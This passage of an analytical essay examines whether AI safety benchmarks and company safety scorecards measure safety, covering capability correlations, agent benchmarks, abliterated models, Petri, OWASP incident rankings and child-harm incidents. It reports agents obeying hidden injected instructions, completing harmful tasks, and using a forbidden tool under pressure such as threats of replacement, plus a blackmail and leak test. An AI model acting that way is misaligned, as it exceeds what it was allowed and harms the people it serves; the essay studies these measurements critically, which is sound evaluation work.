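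A high correlation with capability counts against a score only if the score is used to support certain claims. A hospital that wants the model with the fewest dangerous answers may not care whether a model avoids them through better knowledge or through safety training. But a developer that credits its safety work for a higher TruthfulQA score has to rule out that it just trained a bigger model. A low correlation doesn't validate a score, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

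### Newer tests of AI agents

The most direct follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. Eighteen models had usable results on three of them. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

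The benchmarks ranked the models very differently. These four show how far apart the results could be, on scales where 1 is safest:

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised as safe | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

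Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and nearly the worst InjecAgent score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak agent can do well on it without refusing anything.

The median correlation between the benchmarks was 0.22. R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but across all 18 it was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Parallel analysis, the check for chance patterns used in factor analysis, kept no factors. Wang and colleagues therefore make no claim about a common factor, and 18 models are too few to settle whether one exists. They expected some disagreement, since the benchmarks target different behaviours. This disagreement doesn't make any of the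 benchmarks invalid, but a buyer can't substitute one for another.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between scores and capability, which they measured with two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. More capable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse on a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). Adding newer models weakened the second correlation to −0.16 across 40 models, though the change could be due to chance.

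After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports using AgentHarm to measure such compliance, but not safety in general.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove capability from the test. An agent gets a task and two tools, and is told that either tool would complete the task but that one is harmful and forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error. Messages then put the agent under growing pressure, for example from deadlines or the threat of replacement. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent ever uses the forbidden tool.

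OpenAI's o3 used it in 10.5 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79 per cent. Across 12 models, safety correlated at only about 0.10 with ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that safety under pressure is largely separate from capability, but 12 models are too few to establish that. By the usual formula, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

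### Why the correlations differ

Much of the difference comes from what the benchmarks test. ETHICS and TruthfulQA questions have right answers, which a better-informed model is more likely to give. PropensityBench prompts identify the forbidden tool, so knowledge gives a model little advantage. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing tests of knowledge from tests of behaviour, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation with capability.

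The scoring rule can change how closely a single benchmark tracks capability. R-Judge's headline measure is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, because about 53 per cent of the records are unsafe. That is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored.

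The correlation also depends on which models are tested, and it tends to be higher when they differ more in ability. Ren and colleagues included models ranging from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024. If capability and a safety score correlate at 0.80 in a mixed group, the correlation falls to about 0.55 in a group with half the spread in capability, even if the underlying relationship is the same. A benchmark that looks independent of capability among a few leading models may therefore correlate strongly with it across the whole market.

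These studies define capability differently. LMArena ratings reflect people's preferences as well as models' ability, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between those ratings and their own capability score. An imprecise measure of capability would make the correlation in PropensityBench look weaker than it is.

A publisher can address most of this by calculating the correlation between its own score and capability on current models, and reporting the margin of error. It can also compare models of similar capability. When Wang and colleagues did this, a model's developer explained roughly a third of the variation on the blackmail and leaking test and more than half on the jailbreak test, though each developer had only a few models in the comparison. Still, a score that differs between equally capable models from different developers reflects at least something other than capability.

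A company's grade may partly reflect its size, because a large developer can afford to train stronger models, employ more safety staff and publish longer reports. Nine companies are too few to separate these effects.

### Models with their refusals removed

Cronbach and Meehl supported their imaginary anxiety test by showing that patients diagnosed with anxiety scored higher than other people. Testers call this a known-groups comparison. AI researchers can create such groups by editing the internal workings of a model that refuses harmful requests so that it mostly stops refusing. The edited model, which they call "abliterated", should have about the same abilities as the original, so a safety score ought to separate the two.

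In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to test SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations with no suitable benchmark in their own language. An auditor model plays a user in a scenario, the model under test replies, and a third model judges the conversation. The researchers tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, with and without refusals, on eight Norwegian scenarios.

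SimpleAudit passed the test of telling the ordinary model from the edited one. When the auditors and judges were capable enough, a random run of the ordinary model had an 89 to 100 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random run of the edited one. The scores also depended more on which model was being tested than on which auditor or judge was used.

They then applied the same test to Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which has 38 dimensions. They compared a medium-sized model with and without refusals to test for safety, and a small ordinary model with a large one to test for size. A dimension counted as responding if its average score changed by at least half a point on a ten-point scale and the change was statistically significant.

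| What the dimension responded to | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals only | 4 | cooperating with misuse |
| Model size only | 4 | how realistic the scenario seems |
| Both | 6 | concerning behaviour in general |
| Neither, although it came up regularly | 3 | encouraging a user's delusions |
| Neither, because it came up rarely or never | 21 | |

Only ten of the 38 dimensions detected the missing refusals. If each of those ten changed by two points and the rest stayed the same, the overall average would change by about half a point. Petri's developers designed it to discover unexpected behaviour, and a dimension that rarely applies can still help with that. The 21 dimensions that did not respond may do so in other scenarios, since eight Norwegian conversations give a model few opportunities for most kinds of misconduct. But anyone who averages Petri's dimensions into a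 safety score should first check which ones respond to safety in the intended setting.

A known-groups test is easy to pass. A program that only counted refusals would also separate these models, without measuring deception or manipulation. The groups also differ far more than the models a buyer would normally compare. Gautam and colleagues found that with GPT-5 as the auditor, all the ordinary models got similarly poor scores, because GPT-5 provoked failures so effectively that the differences between them were hidden.

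Their claim that ten runs are enough to bring scores within about one point on a 100-point scale is too optimistic, because they compared the average of ten runs with the average of nine of those same runs. A single run was typically 8.3 points from the average. If runs are independent, an average of ten would still typically be nearly three points from the average of a very large number of runs.

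Nobody can edit a company in this way, but when a company drops a commitment, researchers can compare its old and new policies. If a rubric gives both policies the same score, it doesn't measure that commitment.

### An expert ranking and an incident record

Comparing groups known to differ in safety tests whether a score can respond to safety at all. Incidents provide a harder test because they show what went wrong outside the laboratory. OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most important risks for software built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, two of the project's leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), compared expert votes with 6,639 incidents from public databases. About 29 practitioners had voted on the importance of 20 candidate risks. Language models sorted the incidents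 among the same risks, and a statistical model corrected the counts for estimated sorting errors.

The two rankings hardly agreed. On the 17 risks that Lambros and Wilson could compare, weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The true agreement could be moderate, or no better than chance. These were the largest differences:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents (90% interval) |
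|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that take over a system) | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Planting false information in an agent's memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through the tools an agent connects to | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Deliberate use of AI as a weapon | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

The experts could still be right, because they voted on importance, which includes severity, while the incident ranking counts a minor leak and a major breach equally. Attacks on agents' memory and tools are new, so they have had little time to appear in databases. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low partly because companies defend against it. If so, effective warnings reduce the number of incidents that could confirm them.

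The incident ranking relies on labels that vary widely in accuracy. When Lambros and Wilson checked them, the share of correct labels ranged from 93 per cent for some risks to 13 per cent for one. They did not check the labels for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, a database of AI controversies, although misinformation ranks high in large part because of that database.

Lambros and Wilson still describe the experts' ranking as "robust". They tested this by checking whether any of four language models could label a set of incidents more accurately than the original method did, and none could. That result supports the labels, but it isn't evidence about whether the experts ranked the risks correctly. The 2026 list also gives the incident data a quarter of the weight, so the same incidents are no longer independent evidence for the list.

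### Incidents involving children

A study from October 2026 raises a different question, which is whether testing models covers the failures that lead to harm. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children and assigned each a main cause:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
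| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or a technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. In another, a weapons detector at an American school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues classify the second case as a technical fault, but add that no person had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

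Despite the title, Jiao and colleagues did not compare benchmark scores with incidents, so their counts can't show that models with good scores caused harm as often as models with bad ones. The counts also don't show that model tests are relevant to only 15 per cent of the cases. An image model that refused to undress children would have prevented some of the misuse. A benchmark with child users could have caught a case that Jiao and colleagues class as a deployment failure, in which Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

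Assigning causes also takes some judgment. Two annotators coded the incidents independently, and on a sample of 150 their agreement on causes was 0.67 by Krippendorff's alpha, which supports only tentative conclusions. The coding also gives each incident a single main cause, although several failures often contribute. Even so, only a large shift in the coding would overturn the finding that most of these incidents depended on who used a system, where and under what supervision, which a model's safety score can't capture by itself.

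### Reporting bias and missing denominators

An incident gets into a database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. Jiao and colleagues point out that this favours sudden, shocking or illegal events. A chatbot that gradually makes a lonely teenager dependent on it may never produce an event to report.

Counts are misleading for another reason, because widely used models have more opportunities to cause harm. The number of incidents on record is the amount of use multiplied by the rate of harm and by the share of harm that becomes public. With invented figures:

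| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 billion | 200 million |
| Harmful conversations per billion | 20 | 250 |
| Harmful conversations | 60 | 50 |
| Share that becomes public | 50% | 20% |
| Incidents on record | 30 | 10 |

Model A has three times as many recorded incidents as Model B, but each conversation with Model B is more than twelve times as likely to cause harm. A safety index that ranked A above B would therefore be right, even though it would appear to conflict with the incident record.

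To test a score properly against incidents, a researcher would need a consistent rule for reporting incidents and data on how much people use each model and for what. Mandatory reports of serious incidents, such as those the EU code requires, should eventually help make reporting consistent, but developers would have to disclose the usage data. Until then, incidents are better for finding harms that a rubric has left out than for checking how it ranks models.

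### Catastrophes that have not happened

There is almost nothing to compare scores with for the worst risks. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so companies graded A have the same record on these risks as companies graded F.

A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 45 per cent every year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of five years without one. By the usual statistical standard, five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual risks above about 45 per cent.

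Waiting for more data doesn't help much either. If a rubric correctly identified five companies that each had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, while every other company had almost none, there would still be a 60 per cent chance that none of the five would cause one in a decade. There would then be no catastrophe to confirm the rubric's ratings, even though they were right.

Researchers have to use substitutes for catastrophes, such as near misses, uplift trials and simulations. Wang and colleagues describe their own outside measures as substitutes, and say that none of them estimates harm in real use. A substitute is informative only if it has the same causes as the catastrophe. For example, a company's record on leaked chat logs may be some evidence of its general discipline, but not much evidence of whether it could contain a model that was trying to escape.

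### Whether ratings change companies

A scorecard with imprecise grades might still be worth publishing if it led companies to act more safely. The Future of Life Institute wants its scorecard to do this, and gives each company recommendations that could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some concern conduct. For example, it advises OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before that use becomes widespread. A company could meet others by writing a document, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

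Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says the index is working. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now took part, after little interest at first. Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and he gave no example of its impact that outsiders could check. Participation has risen over the life of the index, as he said, but the number of companies taking part has stopped growing. Five of eight took part in the December 2025 edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and five of nine did in July 2026. Answering the survey also earns credit in the index, so participation is a weak sign of any wider change.

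Some companies have improved between editions. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported "incremental progress" at some of them in July 2025. A year later, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, and its rewards for finding flaws covered catastrophic risks. But it gained one of those places because xAI fell below it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The deadlines are at least as good an explanation for these changes as the index. The institute still found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

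The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The promise to pause was one of the most important commitments in the frameworks, and the companies changed it while the institute was grading those frameworks.

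The four companies' retreat is strong evidence that grades were not enough to make them keep their promises, though the grades may still have delayed or limited the retreat. The four also hold the top four places in the index, partly because a company has to make a pledge before it can weaken one. A company could therefore retreat along with its closest rivals and keep its rank.

The institute can have little influence on a company that rejects its standards. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models and that businesses can download these models' weights and add the controls they need. If Mistral believes that, a low grade gives it reason to criticise the index rather than change its practices.

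If a company adopts a recommendation in the year it was announced, that doesn't show that the announcement caused the change, but a rubric's publisher could test this with an experiment. It could draw up 40 new recommendations, announce 20 of them, chosen at random, to companies, and privately record progress on all 40. If companies adopted 30 per cent of the announced recommendations within a year and 10 per cent of the others, the announcement would probably explain most of the difference. Outside auditors would then have to check whether the companies had changed their practices or only their documents.
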